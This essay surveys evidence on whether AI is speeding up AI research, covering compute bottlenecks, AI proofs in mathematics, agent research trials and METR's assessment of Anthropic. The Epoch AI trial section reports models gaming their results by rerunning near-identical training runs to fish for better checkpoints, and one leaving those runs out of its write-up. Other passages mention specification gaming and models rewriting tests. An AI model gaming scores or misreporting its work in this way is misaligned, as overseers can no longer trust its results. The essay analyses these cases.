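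Small experiments can also replace large ones. Whitfill and Wu describe a laboratory whose research compute budget covers one full-size experiment. If experiments a thousandth of that size are just as informative, it can run 1,000 of them instead. But they point out that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. If AI systems learned to draw the same conclusions from experiments a ten-thousandth of full size, the laboratory could run ten times as many, but this would be a one-time gain. AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to keep removing the bottleneck.

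More efficient training methods do not automatically make large experiments cheaper. If the company uses them to train a more capable model with its full budget, experiments close to that model's size will cost as much as before. The company can run more experiments at the old scale, but their usefulness depends on whether the results carry over to the larger model. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* grants that superhuman researchers might be able to design large models from small tests, and that a rapid acceleration is conceivable at that stage.

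People have got around bottlenecks in other industries. Technologik gives the example of Indian drug companies in the 1990s, which avoided the slow and expensive Western approach to research and development by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. They still needed years of trial and error and had to deal with regulators before they changed the industry. A real bottleneck can therefore be temporary, but if getting around it takes five years, a forecast of an explosion within months would be wrong.

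### What would separate the two views?

If companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on experiments while AI labour gets cheaper, that would suggest a bottleneck. Suppose AI labour becomes half as expensive relative to compute for experiments. If σ is 2, companies will use so much more AI labour that their spending on it doubles relative to their spending on experiments. If σ is 0.5, that relative spending will fall by about 30%, because the extra labour is of little use without more experiments. This evidence is rough, since companies may also change their spending because they expect different kinds of research to be useful.

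Another clue is how often methods that AI systems discover on small models also work on large ones. The more often they do, the weaker the case that a shortage of full-size experiments would hold progress back.

Experiments on research itself would provide better evidence, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure σ. A company could, for instance, randomly assign some teams many more AI agents and others more compute for experiments, then compare how much each group improved the company's models. If more agents alone kept producing large gains, labour would be replacing compute.

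By the formula in the first table, doubling labour with fixed compute raises research effort 1.46-fold if σ is 2 and 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5. A trial could easily miss that difference. With 100 times as much labour, research effort rises 30-fold if σ is 2 but only 1.98-fold if σ is 0.5. A modest acceleration in the early stages of automation is therefore compatible with both views. The clearest test would be a very large increase in AI labour without a matching increase in chips.

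## Is AI research as open to automation as mathematics?

Mathematics shows what a very large increase in AI labour can achieve in a field that needs no experiments. In 2023 AI systems could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by late 2026 they were settling conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research will change just as quickly. The progress in mathematics is a major reason he now expects superintelligence much sooner than he did earlier in the year.

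Patel's argument rests on verifiable tasks, which models can practise many times because a computer can check the results easily and automatically. Mathematics is full of such tasks, and he thinks AI research is too.

### What AI did in mathematics

In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) writes that unreleased models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in 2025, and that a year later AI systems were resolving major open questions by themselves. Three results from 2026 show how the work was divided between people and AI.

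The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions made of polynomials that turn n numbers into n other numbers. It states that if a certain determinant, calculated from the function's slopes, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can reverse the first. Litt (2026) reports in *The End of Mathematics* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. Finding a counterexample is hard, but checking one takes only algebra. A mathematician can confirm that the determinant is constant and non-zero, then find two inputs that give the same output, which proves that the function can't be reversed.

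In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in 88 hours, using 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each. In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher, Patel estimates that a person thinking full time would need about 4,000 years to get through that many tokens.

People played a larger part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a known estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude in November 2026. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof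 is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified every step the next day. No readable version exists, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

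Litt notes that some autonomous results are "last mile" work, in which AI finishes a problem after deep recent work by people. Different models also tend to solve the same problems. Three groups proved Feige's conjecture, a question about probability, almost simultaneously and in very similar ways, and two of them disclosed that AI had found the proof.

### Why AI research might follow

Patel thinks AI systems succeeded in mathematics because they combine great persistence with a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He expects these strengths to matter even more in AI research because its aims are different. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, and they value a solved problem partly for the theory it leads to, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can read would be disappointing as mathematics. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new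 method makes training more efficient or models more capable, and they would happily use one that nobody understood.

His example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Many people had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a good way to pass information across long sequences. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

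Hindsight makes the example look more convincing than it is. The ingredients were available in 2015, but so were those of many designs that would have failed, and nobody yet knew which combination to build.

### Who chooses the questions?

*Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (Ord, August 2026) argues that proof is only one layer of mathematics. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, which computers took over in the twentieth century. Software then took over much of the work of solving equations. AI is now taking over proof, but Ord thinks the deeper work of finding the right questions and opening new fields remains.

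Good mathematical questions are hard to find because there are so many possible questions. If a line of text holds 80 characters, each of which can be any of 100 symbols, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible lines, most of them meaningless. A machine that checked a million strings a second until the last stars burned out, in perhaps 100 trillion years, could not get through even all the strings of 14 symbols. A mathematician must therefore find good questions while looking at only a tiny fraction of the bad ones. Ord sees very little evidence about whether AI systems can do this. Nobody has a good benchmark for this ability, so developers also lack an automatic reward for training it.

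He tries to measure how much a question contributes. A yes-or-no question and its answer together make a proposition, and the answer is a single bit, so if a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the question accounts for 199. But this measures how much a person has to specify, which can be very different from the effort involved. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and mathematicians have spent 167 years trying to determine whether it is true.

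Ord thinks mathematicians usually prove most of a field's profound and reachable theorems within a few decades, which is why new fields matter. Probability theory, for example, which dates from the seventeenth century, gave people questions they could not even have stated before. If AI research works the same way, progress from systems that can only answer well-defined questions might be rapid for a while and then slow down.

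Patel points out in reply that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, without being able to ask powerful questions or invent new fields. He infers that they could also achieve a great deal in AI research without those abilities.

He is right that AI companies start with a clear goal, such as the same performance for less compute. But somebody still has to decide which of the endless possible changes to try, which Ord compares to choosing a hypothesis in science. Bad choices also waste more in AI research than in mathematics, because a failed training method may use up days of scarce computing time as well as the tokens that a failed proof would waste.

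Ord writes that AI may also take over the work of choosing questions, possibly very quickly.

### Is there a score worth raising?

Cindy Wu made a different objection on X, that a model can improve a score only after somebody has defined it. She considers turning vague aims into scores that models cannot game "most of the game of making AGI". For example, a company that rewards a model for passing software tests may end up with a model that rewrites the tests. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim at it.

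Patel replied on 24 November 2026. For the main stage of training, he pointed to held-out loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that developers kept out of its training data. He suggested three more measures that do not depend on any particular training method:

- how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen;
- how fast a model that has read nothing written after 1700 works out general relativity;
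- how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

He also argued that methods developed for one purpose often work for others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models became useful in many other fields. He thinks the main improvements in data have come from people who were experts only in machine learning, so an AI system good at machine learning could make them too.

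Two of his measures already show the problem that worries Wu. In the same reply, Patel says that current AI systems are worse than humans at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos, so the number of open problems a model solves is a poor guide to its general ability. GPT-6 Astra has also mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when its reasoning is preserved between moves. The general-relativity test is harder to exhaust, but each attempt would require training a new model on old texts.

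Held-out loss is much harder to game, but a lower loss does not always mean a more useful model. The loss is the average number of bits per token, which is also the measure of compression. Suppose a new method lowers the loss by 0.01 bits on each of 999 tokens in a passage, or about 10 bits in total. The remaining token is the answer to a calculation, and its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/16, which adds 3 bits. The total loss on the passage falls by about 7 bits, although the model now gives the right answer one time in 16 instead of one time in two.

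Large falls in loss have generally come with greater ability, so Patel's point about general methods is strong. The connection is looser for small improvements, which make up much of everyday research. Loss is also of little help in judging the later stages of training, where, as Lambert objects, developers must improve many abilities at once without damaging others. Held-out loss is a poor way to compare sets of training data, because each model is best at predicting text like its own training data. Patel's own study of training data, with Jerry Han, compared models by benchmark results instead.

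Some research tasks can be measured well. One task in Vals AI's *RSI Index* gives an agent 24 hours and one chip to write a program that compresses 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. The program must rebuild the text exactly, and its own size counts towards the total, which leaves little room for cheating. The starting method needed 36.5 megabytes. Claude Fable 5.2 reduced this to 15.6 at a cost of $443, almost matching the 15.5 of a leading existing program.

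Other measures have loopholes. In one test, agents had to train a network to recognise small pictures with 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 led both at the task and at exploiting gaps in the rules.

### Epoch AI's attempt to have AI reinvent a method

Agents have occasionally beaten published methods. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, describe one run in which an agent outperformed the solution from a paper that a leading conference had highlighted in 2025, but agents could not do this reliably. Epoch AI wanted to know whether newer models could carry out the whole process of discovery, from the first idea to a working method.

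In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen. In ordinary trial-and-error training, a model learns only whether an attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses feedback such as error messages, and lets the model teach itself from its mistakes.

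| Model | Had it seen SDPO? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably, in training | Tried SDPO and gave up; fell short |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably, in training | Highest score, but fell short |

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain before Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, and it seems to have copied earlier techniques. The 2% for Fable 5 comes from the full report by Owen (2026) and is so small that the summary counts it as no improvement. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of SDPO without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5 also failed to match SDPO when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the SDPO paper, so implementing an idea was an obstacle as well as coming up with one.

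Sol and Fable 5 both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Scores vary by chance from run to run. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing.

This trick exposes a weakness in the comparison with mathematics. Lean will reject a false proof however many times an agent submits it, but a noisy experiment, repeated often enough, will eventually produce a good score for a useless method. AI research has plenty of automatic checks, but many of them become less reliable as an agent makes more attempts. Researchers can repeat the winning run to see whether the gain persists, though this takes more compute.

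### Two unpublished research questions

Much research has no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. One question was whether developers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

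Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credits for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. The human authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

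The agents went wrong mostly in choosing what to do next. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on weak evidence, and then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

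Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents. Sol had the opposite problem with money, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, but it too ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It reported its negative result honestly, whereas in Epoch AI's trial the same model had inflated its score and left the repeated runs out of its write-up. Two cases are weak evidence, but the difference fits Wu's objection, since only Epoch AI's task had a score to raise.

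The AI reviewers may matter more than the failed papers. They never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of self-review, and they noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. If AI systems can judge research reliably, developers could use those judgements as a training reward, which would make open-ended research more like a verifiable task. This study does not show whether they can, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

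The study has other weaknesses, most of which Kirgis and colleagues point out. It covers only two papers, the graders knew that AI had written them, and the agents had no option to report failure. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close.

### Do these failures predict later ones?

In 2024 AI systems could barely solve problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and a forecast based on those results would have been badly wrong. Owen and Bye make a similar point about their own trial, calling progress exceptionally fast and saying that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Sol and Fable 5 already have successors, so there is no good reason to treat 15% as a lasting limit.

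The scores may also understate AI's ability. SDPO is a published success, and many human researchers would have found nothing comparable with the same 3,000 hours of chip time. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic has deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's trial, they may have contributed to the low score of 2%.

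But the precedent from mathematics applies to some of these failures more than others. A computer can easily check whether an agent kept to its budget, obeyed a page limit or implemented a known method correctly, so developers can train models to do these things better. It is much harder to check whether an agent was right to abandon an idea after five hours. Progress on such decisions could still be fast, especially if AI reviewers prove reliable, but success at proving theorems is weak evidence that it will be.

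Progress in mathematics is much better evidence that AI will take over the checkable parts of AI research than that it will take over the open-ended parts. Kirgis and colleagues accept that faster AI development may not require open-ended research. How much automating the checkable parts would speed up research overall depends on how much of the work they make up. If people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, and this takes a fifth of research time today, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a factor of five.

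## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use AI systems for much of their own research, so researchers can look for a speed-up in the companies' records. The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they were before October 2025, probably in large part because of AI. OpenAI's agents are completing more research tasks without help, but Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up.

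### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use; METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to test those models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

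The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its public index had been rising by about 14 points a year. If AECI scores had been rising at that rate before October 2025, they would now be rising by about 27 points a year (95% confidence interval 21 to 39).

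After also considering other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate may not apply to work without clear right answers, and Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier pace was unusually slow. Suppose Anthropic's best score used to rise by 10 points a year while the best score from any company rose by 14. If Anthropic now leads and gains 19 points a year, its pace is 1.9 times its own earlier pace but about 1.4 times the industry's earlier pace. Other companies may also tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them less informative.

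Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says this removed more than half of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to estimate how strong the feedback loop is. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this finding largely on trust.

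In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence, and he reads METR as implying this. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

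### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about this. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the gains in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

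That leaves compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because otherwise they cannot test their extra ideas. He uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45.

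If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company also quadruples their compute, progress becomes four times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it only 2.1 times as fast. In this model, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%, so AI's share falls from 80% to 44%.

Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what a company ought to do, not from Anthropic's records. If chips are hard to get, Anthropic may have added far fewer than the model predicts, and AI would account for more of the speed-up. METR may also have counted the benefit of extra experiments as part of AI's contribution, since the experiments would have been less useful without AI to design and run them. Separating AI's contribution from that of added chips still matters a great deal for a software-only explosion, because any part of the speed-up that depended on adding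 chips could not continue.

The role of experiments also affects how much faster researchers must be working. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Suppose that training compute and training methods each used to contribute half of a year's progress. If compute's contribution stays the same, methods must contribute three times as much as before, or one and a half years' worth, to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

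She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally for finding better methods. If only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so a twofold to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to perhaps tenfold because faster research also uses up easy discoveries faster. But if Anthropic increased its compute for experiments in step with labour, as Tadepalli supposes, doubling or tripling both would have been enough at the start. The same benchmark scores are therefore compatible with very different gains in researchers' productivity.

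### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic published its own assessment in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just below 2 and described a speed-up of more than 2 as plausible, although Anthropic thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore compatible with Anthropic's best estimate, but "about twice as fast" would have been more informative.

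The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. As Cotra explains, Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Cotra concluded from this review that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones.

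### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its AI agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Doubling the success rate does not double the speed of research. Suppose a project consists entirely of such tasks, and every task an agent completes takes no human time. By Amdahl's law, a success rate of 23% would make the project 1.3 times as fast, and 46% would make it 1.85 times as fast. In practice, people also have to check the results and deal with the failures, and some research tasks take much longer than four hours. But agents can also do useful work that nobody would have had time for,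 which this calculation leaves out.

The success rates also depend on which tasks people give to agents. They will understate the models' progress if staff assign harder tasks as the models improve, and overstate it if staff learn to avoid tasks that agents often fail.

Google DeepMind's results suggest otherwise. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that the company's internal index of model capabilities had continued to rise at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and to investment in its organisation.

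In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This and the October statement can both be true if he meant only that AI helps to build its successors. AI could be needed to keep up the old pace as research gets harder, without making progress faster. The October statement is better evidence about speed because it came with measurements.

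Google's report shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without improving its models any faster. The report does not refute METR's finding, because companies can use AI differently and the effect may appear at one before another. But if Google's pace has not changed, it is too early to assume that Anthropic's doubling holds across the industry.

### What staff surveys and counts of code can show

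Evidence about individual researchers is plentiful but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that each line of code was as useful and concise as before, but AI systems can easily write more lines than a task needs. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

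Staff surveys give still larger numbers. Informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system produced estimates as high as 12 times in October 2026, but METR gave them little weight because respondents had put so little thought into their answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised basic questions about an earlier survey, such as what the company asked and how long people spent answering. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report also found that a staff survey in the report gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

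Controlled trials avoid some of these problems, but they have become harder to run. In a trial of AI coding tools, METR (2026) found that developers were leaving out the tasks they expected AI to help with most. The most active AI users were also probably missing from the trial. METR therefore thought its estimate of the speedup was likely a lower bound. Because surveys probably exaggerate the effect of AI and trials probably understate it, neither can establish how much faster research has become.

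Anthropic also collects data on how much of its research Claude can lead. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extrapolated from the company's internal data that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027. Even on that projection, people were still leading most of the work in late 2026.

### Do public benchmarks show a change of pace?

A sceptic can reasonably ask whether published results show the obvious break we would expect if AI were transforming research. They do show an acceleration, but it came earlier and had a different main cause. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability, ranging from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite in finite time, and tested how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this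 to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People developed the first of these models, so the acceleration is not evidence that AI had begun to speed up research.

Another of the three measures was METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep rapidly increasing the share of compute they used for learning by trial and error once that share was large.

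The more recent change is harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz accepts that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This is a good answer to the sceptic, but it depends on data that only Anthropic and METR have.

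Public scores have since given it some support. Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take more than four months, but GPT-6 Astra had set the previous record only in September. New records come in uneven jumps, though, so a single jump doesn't establish a trend.

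Benchmarks also become less precise as models approach the maximum score. Understanding AI makes this point about METR's tests. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could tell that it was better than earlier models but not by how much, and an apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact. Near-perfect scores can also hide a real acceleration because they have little room to rise. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic had become less sure of its low risk rating partly because its best tests of this kind had reached their ceiling.

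### Rising revenue and spending

AI progress could accelerate because companies have more money to spend, even if research productivity doesn't improve. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. Companies can spend the added revenue on compute to train larger models and run more experiments.

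Even this growth may not show that any company is accelerating. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share increases. If one company starts with $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. An index that tracks the best model from any company can accelerate for the same reason when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

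METR avoids this problem by comparing Anthropic with its own past. It also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Spending on experiments could still be a cause, so Tadepalli's objection is stronger than a general appeal to rising budgets.

### Do the companies benefit from reporting a speed-up?

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares could gain if people believe its products are improving unusually fast. Anthropic also chose which evidence the public could see. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received and declined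 a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

But not all of the company's incentives favour exaggeration. Admitting to a twofold speed-up meant crossing a threshold in its own safety policy, and the company played the figure down in its public report in August. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI also described its faster research that month while its chief scientist called for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Such warnings may also make a company's technology sound impressive, so they do not prove that its figures are right.

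According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so its conclusion does not look like one it set out to confirm. The conclusion still depended on what Anthropic chose to show METR.

### A doubling, a steady acceleration or an explosion?

Even a perfect measurement showing that progress was twice as fast as before over one year would not show how fast it will be afterwards. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 14 points a year, or 3.5 points a quarter. The table shows three invented paths that each gain about 28 points in the first year. On the first path, the pace doubles once and stays there. On the second, each quarter's gain is two points larger than the last. On the third, each quarter's gain is 50% larger than the last.

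| Points gained | One-off doubling | Steady acceleration | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Quarter 2 | 7 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Quarter 3 | 7 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Quarter 4 | 7 | 10 | 11.8 |
| Whole first year | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Whole second year | 28 | 60 | 144 |

In the first year, the steady and explosive paths never differ by more than two points a quarter. A company finishes only a few leading models a year, and an error of two or three points in one score could hide the difference. In the second year, the gap becomes wide enough to detect even with rough measurements.

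A doubled pace could also fade. Suppose staff numbers and software efficiency both triple every year, and four times as much research labour makes progress twice as fast. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and then stops improving their work, the pace doubles at first. But faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so in the standard model the pace falls to 1.4 times the old one after a year and 1.2 times after two. The productivity boost from AI would have to triple every year to keep the pace doubled, going from fourfold to twelvefold in the first year. Cotra therefore argues that sustaining a faster pace requires ever more help from AI.

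A lasting doubling is still compatible with a feedback loop that is too weak to run away. If the loop's strength is one half, each gain leads to another gain half as large, and the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

Progress then settles at twice the pace that people and chips would achieve without the loop. With a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, as Naam's calculation implies, the pace would rise by only 11% to 25%. METR's central estimate therefore suggests a stronger loop than Naam's, provided that AI caused most of the speed-up. But if the loop is still getting stronger, the pace would rise past double. It would eventually reach four times the pace without the loop at a strength of 0.75 and ten times at 0.9, and at 1 or above it would never level off.

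The most useful new data would show whether Anthropic's pace of progress keeps rising during 2027 on tests where models are still well below the maximum score. Researchers would also need to know how much compute went into experiments. If progress kept accelerating while staff and research compute grew no faster than before, AI would be the likely cause. If progress slowed whenever growth in the chip supply slowed, that would support Tadepalli's explanation.

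Brinsa points out another useful measure, the date when most of a company's employees get access to each model. Public release can come much later, and some models are never released. Results from other companies would help too. If AI is the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up, Google DeepMind's index should also begin to rise faster as its AI systems handle more code changes without human help.

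## How much weight do forecasts of superintelligence deserve?

Better evidence about AI's effect on research may take another year to arrive, and governments and companies have to plan before then, so they rely partly on forecasts. Believers in superintelligence and sceptics have both made predictions with dates, some of which have passed.

### Predictions and outcomes

The table lists a few of these predictions. Ray Kurzweil's dates come from his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Todd (2026) describes the survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the views of a standing panel of experts and skilled forecasters. Elon Musk's prediction appears in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

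| Source of the prediction | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, within the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, the singularity in 2045 | Still open |
| Survey of AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | Happened in September 2026 |
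| Expert panel, November 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves, or helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | Happened in September 2026 |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |

Vinge and Kurzweil could still be right. But Vinge's forecast covers a 25-year window, and he based it mainly on improvements in computer hardware, so superhuman AI in 2028 would not show that his reasoning was sound.

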